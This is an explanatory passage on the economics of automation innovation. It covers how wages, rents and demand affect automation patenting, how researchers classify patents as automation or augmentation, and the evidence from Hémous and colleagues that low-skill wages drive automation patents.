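| $20,000 | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 20% | 2 |
| $4,000 | $3.6 billion | $4.0 billion | 11% | 1.1 |
| $0 | $4.0 billion | $4.4 billion | 10% | 1 |

The wage rise adds $0.4 billion in every row, but this matters far more to an inventor whose machine was barely profitable before. As the machine cost approaches zero, the elasticity falls towards 1. Software that costs almost nothing to run is near the bottom of the table. Using it to automate a task is worthwhile at almost any wage, so a wage rise increases its profits by a smaller proportion than those of an expensive robot. A weak response of software patents to wages therefore would not show that their inventors ignore labour costs.

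The rule holds employment and the machine cost constant, but both may change. If employers respond to the higher wage by cutting 5 per cent of the jobs, only 95,000 workers are left to replace, and the saving rises by 27 per cent instead of 33. If employment stays the same but machines become 5 per cent more expensive, perhaps because the people who build them also got a raise, the saving rises by 22 per cent.

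Suppose good ideas are scarce enough that patents rise by only half a per cent for each one per cent increase in the saving. The 33 per cent increase in the saving then produces about 15 per cent more patents, so the wage elasticity of automation patenting is still about 1.5. An elasticity above one therefore need not mean that inventors overreact.

The rule also applies only to tasks that people still do. Many patents on automation equipment improve machines that have already replaced workers. In a factory with no welders, a faster welding robot reduces machine costs, and welders' wages no longer directly affect whether it is worth buying.

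A similar calculation works for new tasks. Suppose an invention creates a task in which each of 100,000 workers would produce $50,000 of value a year. At a wage of $40,000, employers and the inventor would have $1 billion a year to share. At $44,000, they would have $0.6 billion. If nothing else changes, the same pay rise that makes the $28,000 machine a third more valuable makes this invention 40 per cent less valuable.

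### Higher demand can encourage both

Often something else has changed, as when welders' pay rises because customers want more welded goods. Autor and colleagues study this case in *New Frontiers* with a two-sector version of the task model, in which each sector stands for an occupation.

Each sector has its own range of tasks and its own threshold dividing the tasks done by people from those done by machines. Workers can move between sectors, but each sector has a fixed stock of capital. Entrepreneurs can automate tasks or create new ones in either sector, and they choose the activity that offers them the best combination of pay and personal preference. Competition makes their pay equal to the value of the innovation.

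When consumers shift their spending towards one sector, its output becomes more valuable. Autor and colleagues reason that this encourages both automation and augmentation there, so occupations with many patents of one kind should also have many of the other. However, their formal result shows only that new-task creation rises relative to automation in that sector. It does not guarantee that automation rises in absolute terms.

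New tasks gain more because capital is the scarcer input in this model. Workers can move in from the other sector but machines can't, so the price of capital rises by more than the wage. In the running example, if higher demand raises the wage and the value of the new task by 10 per cent each and the price of the $28,000 machine by 12 per cent, the payoff to creating the task rises by 10 per cent and the payoff to automation by about 5 per cent. If the machine's price had not changed, the payoff to automation would have risen by 33 per cent, more than the payoff to creating the task.

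The result thus depends on how quickly a growing industry can get more machines. It may be reasonable to assume a fixed stock of machines over a few years, but *New Frontiers* covers decades. Firms can order more machines in that time, which makes the effect of demand on automation's share much harder to predict.

Occupations more exposed to automation patents also tend to be more exposed to augmentation patents. Autor and colleagues find a correlation between the two of 0.58 for 1940–1980 and 0.67 for 1980–2018. Some of this correlation has a simpler explanation than demand, which is that the same patent often counts as both automation and augmentation. About 60 per cent of the links they draw between patents and an occupation's outputs also appear as links to its tasks. A patent for securing data, for example, augments computer systems analysts and automates work for office machine operators.

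Some occupations depart from the pattern. Machinists and cabinetmakers had far more automation than augmentation after 1980, and industrial engineers had the reverse. Demand for an occupation's output can't easily explain such gaps, which probably also reflect what was technically possible.

Autor and colleagues test the demand mechanism on new job titles instead of patents. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new titles in the occupations exposed to it, and demographic shifts that raised demand sped it up. These results support the prediction about new tasks but don't show whether the same demand shocks also raised automation patenting.

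### When employers save more than the economy does

So far the wage has served as the measure of what it costs to use a worker. But in some jobs the wage is well above the social opportunity cost of labour, as it was for the aircraft mechanic replaced by a $70,000 machine. Economists call the difference a rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or employers who pay extra to keep staff motivated. Higher pay for rare skills or dangerous work is not a rent in this sense.

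Suppose the workers in the example earn $40,000 but could earn and produce only $34,000 in their next-best jobs, and the machine costs $36,000. Employers save $4,000 per worker by automating, or $0.4 billion a year. But the machine frees up labour worth only $34,000, so the economy as a whole loses $2,000 per worker, or $0.2 billion. Employers still gain because each displaced worker loses $6,000 in pay.

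Automation with the $28,000 machine is worthwhile for the economy too, but it saves the economy only $6,000 per worker, while employers save $12,000. Rents also reduce the reward for creating new tasks. If a new task produces $50,000 and pays the worker $40,000, the employer and the inventor share $10,000. The economy gains $16,000, because the worker also gains $6,000 by moving from a $34,000 job.

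The elasticity rule makes this more troubling, because the inventions whose payoff responds most strongly to wages can be the ones that add least to output. At a wage of $40,000, the payoff from the machine that wastes $2,000 per worker has a wage elasticity of 10, against 3.3 for the one that saves $6,000. If a union wins a 10 per cent raise and the next-best job still pays $34,000, the private payoff from the wasteful machine doubles while the real loss stays the same.

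Acemoglu and Restrepo show that firms tend to automate high-rent jobs even when the available machines are no better suited to them than to other jobs. In US data from 1980 to 2016, the largest wage losses within the groups of workers most exposed to automation occurred between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as one would expect if machines replaced workers in well-paid jobs and those workers moved to ordinary ones. The lowest-paid members of these groups had no rents to lose, and some jobs at the very top may have been impossible to automate.

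On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' opportunity cost. At that rate, a $40,000 worker would produce about $29,600 elsewhere, so even the $28,000 machine would yield a real saving of only $1,600. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) by 3 per cent over the period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of this gain. In MIT Economics' *Study*, a news article about the paper, Acemoglu says this may be one reason US productivity has grown so little despite an "amazing number of new patents".

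These estimates depend on rents not adjusting when a machine arrives. In the example, the workers and their employer could agree on a wage of $35,000. The workers would still earn more than in their next-best jobs, and the employer would pay less than the machine costs, so it would not buy the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that such efficient bargaining would remove the problem, but respond that exposed workers did move to lower-rent jobs, which suggests that these deals were too rare to prevent the problem. Their model also takes the arrival of new machines as given, so it explains which machines firms adopt but not which ones inventors develop.

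Taxes can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues include rebalancing the tax treatment of investment among their nine policy proposals for pro-worker AI. Suppose there are no rents, so a worker would earn and produce $40,000 in any job, and a machine that can do the worker's current job costs $42,000. The machine isn't worth buying at that price. But if a tax break refunds 10 per cent of the price, the firm pays $37,800 and saves $2,200 by replacing the worker. Taxpayers lose $4,200, so the economy is $2,000 worse off.

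Payroll taxes are a less clear case. If an employer pays $44,000 for a worker who takes home $40,000, the $42,000 machine again looks profitable, but whether it is wasteful depends on what the worker does next. A new employer who pays the same tax will hire the worker only for a job that produces at least $44,000, so the economy gains. If the worker instead leaves paid work and values the free time at $40,000, the economy loses.

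*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) applies the argument about buying machines to inventing them. It extends the 2002 model of directed technical change so that a technology can impose costs on people other than its users, and compares the mix of inventions the market produces with the mix that would be best for society. For automation, the cost to others is the rent that displaced workers lose. The paper also discusses motives other than profit, such as the prestige of matching human performance, but leaves them out of the calculation.

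Acemoglu assumes a rent of 15 per cent, which translates into an external cost of 7 per cent for automation technology. Estimates from automation patents in 66 countries supply an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1.69 and a path-dependence parameter, δ, of 0.23. The best ratio of automation to other technology is then the market's ratio multiplied by

(1 − 0.07)<sup>σ/(1 − δσ)</sup> = 0.93<sup>2.8</sup> = 0.82,

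or 18 per cent below what the market delivers. Path dependence is responsible for part of this gap, because each extra automation invention makes the next one easier. With δ at zero the gap would be about 12 per cent. The welfare loss is about 1 per cent of consumption. If rents are only 7.5 per cent, the gap halves to 9 per cent and the loss falls to 0.2 per cent.

Estimates from about 1,150 firms with automation patents are larger. They put the best ratio 39 or 53 per cent below the market's, depending on the statistical controls, and the welfare loss at 2 or 3 per cent. Acemoglu presents all of these figures as suggestive and urges "ample caution". The patent data help determine the size of the gap but not its direction. The calculation assumes that automation destroys rents and other technology does not, so the market's share of automation has to come out too high.

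## How patents are sorted into automation and augmentation

Acemoglu's estimate of how far the market over-automates uses counts of automation patents, but no patent office keeps such a count. Researchers have developed several ways to infer from a patent's wording or technology codes whether it automates work. The 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus is useful for comparing these methods, because most of them would probably label it automation, but for quite different reasons.

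### Training a program on examples

*Benign Effects of Automation* (Mann and Püttmann, 2023) counts a patent as automation if it describes a machine, algorithm or computer program that carries out a process independently. People may start and supervise it but do not otherwise intervene. The process need not be one that people used to carry out. The definition covers assembly robots and self-checkout kiosks, but also a gaming machine and an information terminal for funeral homes. It excludes ideas too abstract to have an obvious use and minor parts of machines.

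Mann and Püttmann labelled 560 randomly drawn US patents by hand, and a second person reviewed each label. They trained a program on these labels and used it to classify all 5 million US utility patents (the ordinary kind, not design or plant patents) from 1976 to 2014.

The program reduces words to stems, so "automated" and "automatically" both become "automat". The patents contain about 32,000 stems, and Mann and Püttmann kept the 623 that best separated the two groups in the hand-labelled sample. "Automat" was the most informative, followed by stems such as "output", "execut" and "detect".

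To combine these clues, they use a method called Naive Bayes, which treats each stem as independent evidence. Suppose a quarter of all patents are automation, so the odds for any one patent start at 1 to 3. If "automat" appears in 60 per cent of automation patents and 10 per cent of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by six, to 2 to 1. If "input" is twice as common in automation patents, finding that as well raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. (These frequencies are invented.)

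The mail processor has "automatic" in its title and appears to fit the definition, so the program would very likely label it automation even if no clerk had ever sorted mail by hand.

The program agreed with the human labels on 77 per cent of a separate test sample of 199 patents. Its false positive rate was 23 per cent and its false negative rate was 22 per cent. If a quarter of all patents are automation patents, a program with these error rates will flag 37 per cent of patents as automation, and only 53 per cent of those flags will be correct.

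By this measure, automation's share of US patents rose from 23 per cent in 1976 to 59 per cent in 2014. The 1976 figure is no higher than the program's false positive rate, so it is poor evidence of how much automation there was. The rise is more credible, because constant error rates could not create a trend and would make a true increase of 10 percentage points appear as only 5.5. But the error rates may not be constant. Computing and communications had the largest growth in patents, and the program labels most of those patents as automation. If it errs more often on software than on machines, that growth would distort the trend.

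### Labelling technology codes instead of patents

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, look more narrowly for equipment that lets firms replace workers in some tasks. They argue that the wording of a single patent is a weak signal, because applicants can describe the same invention with or without a word like "automatic". The combined wording of many patents under the same technology code is much more informative. They therefore classify the codes first and then label each patent by its codes.

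The sorting begins with machinery, which accounts for about 18 per cent of all patents and includes machine tools, handling equipment, and textile and paper machines. Machinery is divided into about 2,100 categories, each defined by a single detailed code or a combination of codes, such as a machinery code that appears together with a code for computing or control.

They then search the text of about 268,000 European patent applications for keywords, most of which come from earlier studies of factory technology. The list includes robots, numerical control, programmable logic control and 3D printing. "Robot" does not count in a surgical or medical context. Words beginning with "automat" count only if they appear at least five times, or at least twice in the same sentence as a term such as "machine", "warehouse" or "inspect". This rule is meant to exclude inventions such as automatic transmissions.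 "Labor" is also a keyword, because applicants who mention labour usually mean that the invention saves it.

For each category, they calculate

s = applications with at least one keyword / all applications in the category.

The share is 91 per cent for manipulators mounted on wheels or carriages, 77 per cent for milking machine accessories and 13 per cent for portable hoists. A category counts as automation if s is above 0.48, the 95th percentile among the detailed machinery codes. A looser definition lowers the threshold to 0.40, the 90th percentile. Any patent family with at least one automation category counts as an automation innovation.

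Classifying patents by code picks up those that don't use the keywords. Hémous and colleagues give the example of two similar patents for automated storage cabinets. Only one contains any of the keywords, but both count as automation because they share a code. But every other invention with that code also counts as automation, whether or not it saves labour.

Postal sorting machines have their own code, B07C, which Hémous and colleagues include in machinery because some of its subdivisions have a high share of patents containing the keywords. The mail processor counts as automation if at least one of its codes has such a high share. Otherwise it does not, even though its title includes the word "automatic".

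The share of patents classed as automation depends heavily on the cut-off. Hémous and colleagues have data on about 547,000 machinery patent families from 1997 to 2011 with applications in at least two countries. With a cut-off at the 95th percentile, 11 per cent of these families count as automation, compared with 19 per cent at the 90th and about 32 per cent at the 80th.

With the strict cut-off, automation's share of machinery patents worldwide fell from 9.4 per cent in 1985 to 7.5 per cent in 1994, then rose to 19.1 per cent in 2015. More frequent use of the word "automated" is unlikely to explain this trend, because the list of automation codes is the same for every year. Within the average detailed code, the share of patents with a keyword rose only from 19 to 22 per cent between the first and second halves of the period, so most of the increase must come from inventors patenting more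 in codes where automation was already common.

Machinery makes up less than a fifth of all patents, so 19.1 per cent of machinery patents is less than 4 per cent of the total. Mann and Püttmann's figure for US patents a year earlier was 59 per cent. The two figures use different definitions and also cover different patents, because software with no connection to machinery can count only in Mann and Püttmann's.

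### Comparing patents with what workers do

Neither of these methods identifies which workers an invention affects. The economist Michael Webb and, separately, Leonid Kogan and three co-authors try to do this by comparing patents with job descriptions. According to Hémous and colleagues, Webb uses keywords to find patents for robots, software and AI, then matches them to occupations. Kogan and his co-authors take their job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US Department of Labor reference work that lists each job's duties.

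Patents and job descriptions often use different words for the same thing, so counting shared words would miss many matches. Kogan and co-authors instead use word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give words with related meanings similar lists. "Research" and "quantify", for example, are close neighbours even though they have no common root. Each document is then an average of its words, with more weight on the distinctive ones. The similarity of a patent a and a job description b is the cosine of the angle between them:

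similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. If the mail processor is (3, 4) and the duties of a mail handler are (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. If a judge's duties are (5, 0), the score is 15/25, or 0.6. The mail processor therefore counts as a possible replacement for mail handlers. Researchers do not have to choose keywords or label patents by hand.

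However, a patent can resemble a task without describing a machine that takes it over. According to Hémous and colleagues, Kogan and co-authors point out that their measure also captures inventions that make workers' skills obsolete and lead employers to replace those workers with others. For example, a firm might buy drawing software and replace a draughtsman who uses pen and paper with someone who knows the software. The draughtsman loses the job, but the number of people who draw for a living stays the same.

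The two aircraft tools would be as hard to tell apart by text as by technology code. Both patents would describe inspecting and repairing aircraft, so both would probably match a mechanic's tasks.

### Adding what workers produce

Autor and colleagues use Kogan's procedure for both automation and augmentation. For augmentation, they replace the lists of duties with the Census Bureau's index of job and industry titles, which the bureau's staff use to sort the answers people write on census forms. The index has about 35,000 occupational titles, and the bureau adds new ones as they become common, such as "Technician, fingernail" in 2000. Autor and colleagues reason that a title mainly describes what a worker provides, while a list of duties describes how the worker provides it. They delete job titles from the lists of duties to keep the two sources separate.

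For each decade, they score how closely every patent matches every occupation and keep the closest 15 per cent of pairs as links. They do this once using the occupations' duties and once using their titles. They then add up each occupation's links, giving more weight to patents that receive more citations than others of the same age. The logarithm of this total is the occupation's exposure to automation or augmentation.

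Autor and colleagues can count the 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails as augmentation because its text is close to the job titles of people who work on nails. The other three methods have no category for augmentation. The patent does not meet Mann and Püttmann's definition of automation because it describes a treatment rather than a device that works on its own, and it is presumably not in the machinery codes that Hémous and colleagues use. Comparing it with job duties could only show whether it might replace someone.

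Closeness to a job title is still an imperfect sign of augmentation. The patent for a robot that strengthens fingernails without a technician would also contain many words about nails. It would probably match the technician's job title as well as the duties, and so count as both augmentation and automation, even though the technician gains nothing from the robot.

### How far the methods disagree

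Hémous and colleagues compared their strict measure with Mann and Püttmann's on the 737,711 US machinery patents that both had classified. The table shows the percentage of patents in each group.

| | Automation for Mann and Püttmann | Not automation for Mann and Püttmann | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation for Hémous and colleagues | 6.6 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| Not automation for Hémous and colleagues | 23.2 | 67.4 | 90.6 |
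| Total | 29.8 | 70.2 | 100 |

The keyword method and the trained classifier agree on 74 per cent of patents, but labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree on 66 per cent. About 70 per cent of the patents that the keyword method counts as automation are also automation under the classifier, while only 22 per cent of the classifier's automation patents are also automation under the keyword method.

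Elevators account for some of the largest gaps. Mann and Püttmann label 89 per cent of patents for elevator control systems automation, and Hémous and colleagues label 2 per cent. Elevators run without human intervention, but Hémous and colleagues object that they no longer replace anyone. Elevator operators are among the occupations for which Autor and colleagues find far more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980. An improved control system could replace an operator in 1950, but by 1990 it probably just improved an elevator that already ran without one, and a classifier based only on the technology cannot distinguish the two cases.

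The keyword measure is not always stricter than Mann and Püttmann's. It counts every patent for the gripping heads of manipulators as automation, while Mann and Püttmann count only half of them, partly because they exclude inventions that are just parts of a machine.

The disagreement over information technology is more serious. Mann and Püttmann label most computing and communications patents automation. Autor and colleagues rank broad fields by how much their patents augment rather than automate, and instruments and information technology ranks highest. These fields overlap a good deal, though not completely. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether digital invention leans towards replacing workers, depending on which dataset they used.

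A classifier that defines automation broadly can also make inventors look less responsive to wages than they are. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in wages leads to 3 per cent more inventions that replace workers and has no effect on any others. If only half of the patents labelled automation cover such inventions, the labelled total will rise by 1.5 per cent.

### Why there is no single split

Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of augmentation links also count as automation links, so patents cannot be divided into one share that automates and another that augments.

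Out of 100 pairs of a patent and an occupation, the procedure keeps 15 as augmentation links and 15 as automation links. With that overlap, 9 pairs are both, 6 are only augmentation, 6 are only automation and 79 are neither. Automation's share is then 15 per cent of all pairs but 71 per cent of the 21 with a link of either kind. Counting only the 6 pairs that are purely automation lowers the share of the 21 to 29 per cent. Counting each of the 9 pairs that are both once on each side gives 15 automation links out of 30, or 50 per cent.

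The equal totals of 15 and 15 also result from the procedure, not from what inventors did. Because Autor and colleagues keep the closest 15 per cent of pairs in every decade, they would find about the same number of links of each kind even if every inventor had switched from augmentation to automation, though the links would be to different occupations and fields. This is one reason the scores can rank occupations but cannot show whether invention as a whole has shifted towards automation.

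Even comparisons between occupations are difficult, because the two exposures are closely correlated. Autor and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 for 1980 to 2018 in the published version of their paper, up from 0.67 in the working paper, so the two exposures share about half of their variation.

Labelling whole patents instead of pairs does not help, because a researcher would have to decide how much each occupation counts. The patent for securing data, for example, augments systems analysts but automates work for office machine operators. Weighting the occupations by employment, pay or closeness of the match could give different labels.

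Changes over time and differences between industries are easier to measure than the overall split between automation and augmentation. A researcher can ask whether automation patents have grown relative to other machinery patents, or whether one industry's machinery is more automated than another's. The answers still depend on the definition of automation, but they don't require every patent to be classed as one or the other. If the classifier's mistakes stay roughly the same across years or industries, these comparisons can be informative even if the estimated overall split is wrong.

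### Do the labels predict what happened to workers?

If the labels are valid, jobs should change in the expected way where the labelled patents are common. Hémous and colleagues test this on US industries between 1980 and 1998. They link machinery patents to the industries that use the equipment by combining data on who invents it with data on capital goods purchases between industries.

Hémous and colleagues use automation's share of the machinery patents relevant to each industry, which ranges from 4.2 to 11.0 per cent. Simple counts would not work for this test because industries that buy a lot of machinery are exposed to many patents of every kind, and the correlation between the numbers of automation and other machinery patents is 0.99.

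Where this share was one percentage point higher, routine cognitive tasks, such as inspection and control, fell by an extra 1.4 centiles per decade and routine manual tasks by an extra 1.3, measured against the distribution of tasks in 1960. In manufacturing, labour's share of income fell by an extra 1.3 percentage points over the whole period, compared with an average fall of 9.3 points. These results control for how quickly each industry adopted computers, so the measure reflects more than computerisation. Automation was also associated with lower employment in manufacturing, but not clearly in the economy as a whole.

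These are correlations, and an industry that was losing routine work for other reasons, such as import competition, might also have bought more automated machinery. The tracing is also rough. Car repair shops have the highest automation share of any industry in the data, which is hard to reconcile with how much of their work people still do by hand. Still, a meaningless label would be unlikely to predict declines in both routine tasks and labour's share.

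Mann and Püttmann find that industries with more automation patents also invested more in computers, bought more robots and had more routine jobs in 1960. They also find that more automation patents led to higher employment in local labour markets, entirely because of growth in services. Where a large share of manufacturing work was routine, the effect on workers was negative. To avoid picking up inventions that responded to the US labour market, they use patents held by foreigners, universities and governments as an instrument, a source of variation that should affect American jobs only through the technology itself.

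Autor and colleagues use breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as their instrument, because a growing occupation may itself attract inventors. They score each patent on how much its text differs from patents of the previous five years and resembles those of the next ten, and count the top 10 per cent in each decade as breakthroughs. Fields with more breakthroughs had more patents 20 years later. But breakthroughs had no clear relationship with the number of patents in the same field a decade before, which suggests that they did not simply occur where patenting was already common.

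They then compare occupations whose duties or titles were unusually close to those early breakthroughs with others in the same industry, allowing for how close each occupation was to earlier patents in general. Over a decade, a 10 per cent increase in exposure to automation reduced employment by 0.42 per cent, and the same increase in exposure to augmentation raised it by 0.36 per cent. Without the instrument, the estimated effects have the same signs but are only 0.10 and 0.14 per cent. Autor and colleagues suspect that errors in measuring exposure make these estimates too small. More augmentation also led to more new job titles, while automation had no clear effect on them.

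The instrument is valid only if an early breakthrough affects jobs only through the later patents it inspires. But some firms take decades to adopt a new machine, so a breakthrough could still be displacing workers 20 years later without any follow-up inventions. The size of the effects is therefore less certain than their direction. The opposite signs are still strong evidence that duties and titles capture different things, because the automation score would not predict falling employment if it were just a noisy version of the augmentation score.

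Mann and Püttmann's results are compatible with this. When a mail handler loses a job and finds one in a nearby restaurant, employment falls in one occupation but not in the local labour market. Mann and Püttmann's automation patents also include many devices that do tasks no person did before, which may create work without displacing anybody.

All of these tests average over large numbers of patents. Most occupations are linked to dozens of patents in a decade, and some to thousands, so one mislabelled patent, such as a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation, matters little. Mistakes matter more when researchers study individual firms. In the sample that Hémous and colleagues use to estimate the response to wages, the median firm has only two automation patents in 15 years, so one wrong label would change its count by half.

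## Whether automation patents respond to wages

Two automation patents in 15 years are too few to show how any one firm responds to wages, so Hémous and colleagues pool 3,236 firms. These firms account for 53.5 per cent of the world's automation inventions in machinery from 1997 to 2011, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025. A University of Zurich press release, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, describes it as the first strong empirical evidence that firms develop automation technology in response to higher wages.

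Because technology and economic booms also affect wages, finding more automation patents in high-wage countries would not show that wages drive automation patenting. The researchers therefore looked among the inventing firm's customers abroad for wage changes unrelated to the firm itself.

### Measuring what customers pay their workers

Many firms that invent automation equipment sell it to manufacturers in other countries. Siemens, the sample's largest automation innovator, earned 14 per cent of its 2018 revenue in Germany. Its incentive to invent a labour-saving machine therefore depends mostly on wages outside Germany.

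Hémous and colleagues have no list of each firm's customers, so they infer its markets from where it took out machinery patents between 1971 and 1994. Patent protection costs money in each country, and firms usually pay for it only where they expect sales. Larger economies get more weight, but less than in proportion to their size: a country with twice the GDP counts for about 27 per cent more. The wage that matters to a firm is then

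customer wage = sum over countries of (the country's weight for the firm × the wage in that country).

This is a shift-share design, because it combines outside shocks (national wage changes) with each firm's prior exposure to them. The weights stay fixed, so a firm's later move into high-wage markets does not change its measure. Wages are hourly labour costs in manufacturing in 41 countries from 1995 to 2009, with separate figures for workers who did not finish high school and workers with a college degree.

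Suppose two Japanese machine makers each have half their weight in Japan. The first firm's other half is in the United States, and the second's is in Italy. If low-skill wages start equal everywhere and then rise by 10 per cent in Italy alone, the second firm's customer wage rises by 5 per cent and the first firm's does not change. If the second firm's automation patents then grow by 15 per cent relative to the first firm's, the wage elasticity of automation patenting is 3.

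The analysis relates patents to customer wages two years earlier, since research takes time. It compares each firm with its own past and allows for anything that affects a whole industry in a given year. The stricter versions also allow for anything that affects all firms from one home country in a given year, such as a Japanese tax reform. Other controls cover the firm's past inventions and the knowledge available where its inventors work.

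### The estimates

The table gives the percentage change in patents for a 1 per cent rise in wages. Each range covers estimates from three sets of economic controls. The column for all wages shows the sum of the low-skill and high-skill estimates from the same version.

| Wages and comparison used | Automation patents, low-skill wage | Automation patents, high-skill wage | Automation patents, all wages | Other machinery patents, low-skill wage |
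|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and foreign wages, firms from any country | 2.7 to 3.6 | −2.6 to −1.6 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Home and foreign wages, firms from the same country | 2.2 to 3.6 | −2.8 to −1.9 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Foreign wages only, firms from the same country | 4.2 to 5.3 | −4.5 to −2.9 | −0.3 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

As the theory predicts, automation patenting rises with low-skill wages and falls with high-skill wages. Hémous and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in low-skill wages raises automation patenting by 2 to 5%. High-skill wages have the opposite effect, probably because factories need engineers and technicians to program and maintain automated equipment.

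The two effects are about the same size, so they largely cancel if everyone's pay rises by the same percentage. By the rough sums in the table, a general 1 per cent pay rise would change automation patenting by somewhere between −0.6 and 2.4 per cent. An elasticity of 2 to 5 therefore applies when low-skill pay rises and graduate pay stays the same, not when labour costs rise in general.

Other machinery patents by the same firms show no clear response to low-skill wages. Only one of the nine estimates differs from zero at the 10 per cent significance level, and none does at 5 per cent. But this null result is imprecise. In one of the versions that use only foreign wages, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 4, and its upper end is close to the corresponding estimate of 4.2 for automation patents. A more convincing test holds the number of other machinery patents constant.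 The response of automation patents hardly changes, so higher low-skill wages appear to alter the mix of inventions as well as the total.

The effect of low-skill wages tends to be smaller under the looser definition of automation, as one would expect if that definition includes more machines that do not replace workers.

### Could something other than wages explain the result?

Some of the things that change wages could also affect patents directly. The clearest tests of whether wages affect patents are a new minimum wage abroad or a fall in the number of foreign workers, because neither is likely to affect a machine maker except through labour costs.

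The most serious concern is demand. Higher demand for the goods that low-skilled workers make would raise both their pay and their employers' need for machines, making the estimated elasticity too large. A general boom cannot explain the results, because it would raise both low-skill and high-skill wages, which have opposite effects on automation patenting. Hémous and colleagues address more specific shifts in demand by controlling for the size of manufacturing in each firm's markets and, separately, for the size of the industries that rely most on low-skilled workers. With these controls, the low-skill wage elasticity remains between 2.2 and 5.6.

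Other biases would make the estimate too small. A wave of automation in a foreign country would lower low-skill pay there, so more patents would coincide with lower wages. A firm that builds its machines in the country where it sells them also pays the higher wages, which raises the price of the machines. Education is also only a rough guide to whether a machine can do someone's job.

The design does little to rule out the effects of a shock that affects only automation. If a government raised the minimum wage and subsidised robots in the same year, automation patents would rise, other machinery patents might not, and the analysis would attribute the whole increase to wages. Such coincidences would have to happen repeatedly, in several countries, to explain the main result. Removing any one of the six largest countries does not overturn that result.

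To test whether chance could produce the estimates, the researchers gave each country the wage history of a randomly chosen country and repeated the analysis 4,000 times. When they used only foreign wages, fewer than 1 per cent of these random assignments produced a low-skill effect as extreme as the real one. In the other versions of the analysis, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 12 per cent. The timing is also plausible, since the effect of low-skill wages is largest after two years and wages more than two years in the future do not predict patents.

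Every firm in the sample filed at least one automation patent during the period. The elasticity therefore describes how much more or less these firms patent, and it may not apply to firms that have never automated anything.

### Minimum wages and the German reforms

Hémous and colleagues also run their analysis with minimum wages in place of low-skill wages, using data for 22 countries. For some countries with no legal minimum, they use rates set by sector-level bargaining. A 1 per cent rise in the minimum wage leads to 1.8 to 2.2 per cent more automation patents when they include both home and foreign wages. When they include only foreign wages, the estimates range from 1.4 to 2.6 per cent, and the lowest is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

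These results support a causal interpretation, but the estimated effects are surprisingly large. Low-skilled factory workers tend to earn more than the minimum, so a 10 per cent increase in the minimum should raise their average pay by much less than 10 per cent. The estimated effects of minimum wages may partly reflect other changes in low pay.

The second policy test uses Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005. The government deregulated temporary work, subsidised wages for people who were hard to place in jobs, cut social contributions on low-paid jobs and reduced long-term unemployment benefits. Low-skill labour costs stopped rising in 2003, while high-skill costs kept rising. If the theory is right, firms that sold machines to German factories should have shifted away from automation.

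The test leaves out German firms, which the reforms could have affected in other ways. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patenting by foreign firms with a tenth of their exposure in Germany fell by about a quarter relative to firms with none. Other machinery patents did not show the same pattern. Relative to other machinery patents, the exposed firms' automation patents grew about 5 per cent a year faster than those of unexposed firms from 2000 to 2005, and about 6 per cent a year more slowly from 2005 to 2010.

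The reversal came when the theory predicts, given a two-year lag. But the exposed firms were already following a different trend before the reforms, so it is harder to know what they would have done without them. The gap also began to close again after 2010, either because the effect was temporary or because of the 2008–09 recession.

The size of the effect is a bigger problem. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hémous and colleagues consider it consistent with their main estimates. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by 12.3 per cent relative to high-skill pay and to the rest of the world, which, with an elasticity of 2.5, implies a 31 per cent fall in automation patents. However, that calculation assumes that all of a firm's customers are in Germany. If Germany has only a tenth of the weight in a firm's customer wage, that wage falls by about 1.2 per cent and the predicted fall in patents is about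 3 per cent. The measured fall is more than eight times as large. Perhaps the reforms reduced the cost of hiring by more than the wage data show, for instance by making vacancies easier to fill, or something else also discouraged firms that sold to Germany. The Hartz test is decent evidence that cheaper labour reduces automation patenting, but it does not confirm the elasticity.

### What the elasticity means for the mix of patents

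An elasticity of 2 to 5 is large, but it applies to a small part of machinery patenting. If 10 of 100 machinery patents are for automation and low-skill wages rise by 10 per cent, an elasticity of 2 raises the number of automation patents to 10 × 1.1<sup>2</sup>, or 12.1. With the other 90 unchanged, automation's share rises from 10 per cent to 12.1/102.1, or 11.9 per cent. The table gives the new share for other elasticities and for a starting share of 20 per cent, close to the worldwide figure for 2015 under the strict definition.

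| Elasticity | New share, starting from 10% | New share, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 28.7% |

A 10 per cent rise in low-skill wages would raise automation's share of machinery patents from 10 per cent to between about 12 and 15 per cent. If high-skill wages also rise by 10 per cent, the calculations in the earlier table imply a share of between 9.5 and 12.2 per cent. Machinery makes up only about 18 per cent of all patents, so the rise in low-skill wages alone would take automation machinery from 1.8 per cent of all patents to between 2.2 and 2.9 per cent.

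A 10 per cent wage change is also larger than most of the changes used to produce the estimates, since low-skill customer wages have a standard deviation of about 3 per cent after the basic controls. The response to a much larger rise could be weaker if inventors run out of good ideas for machines.

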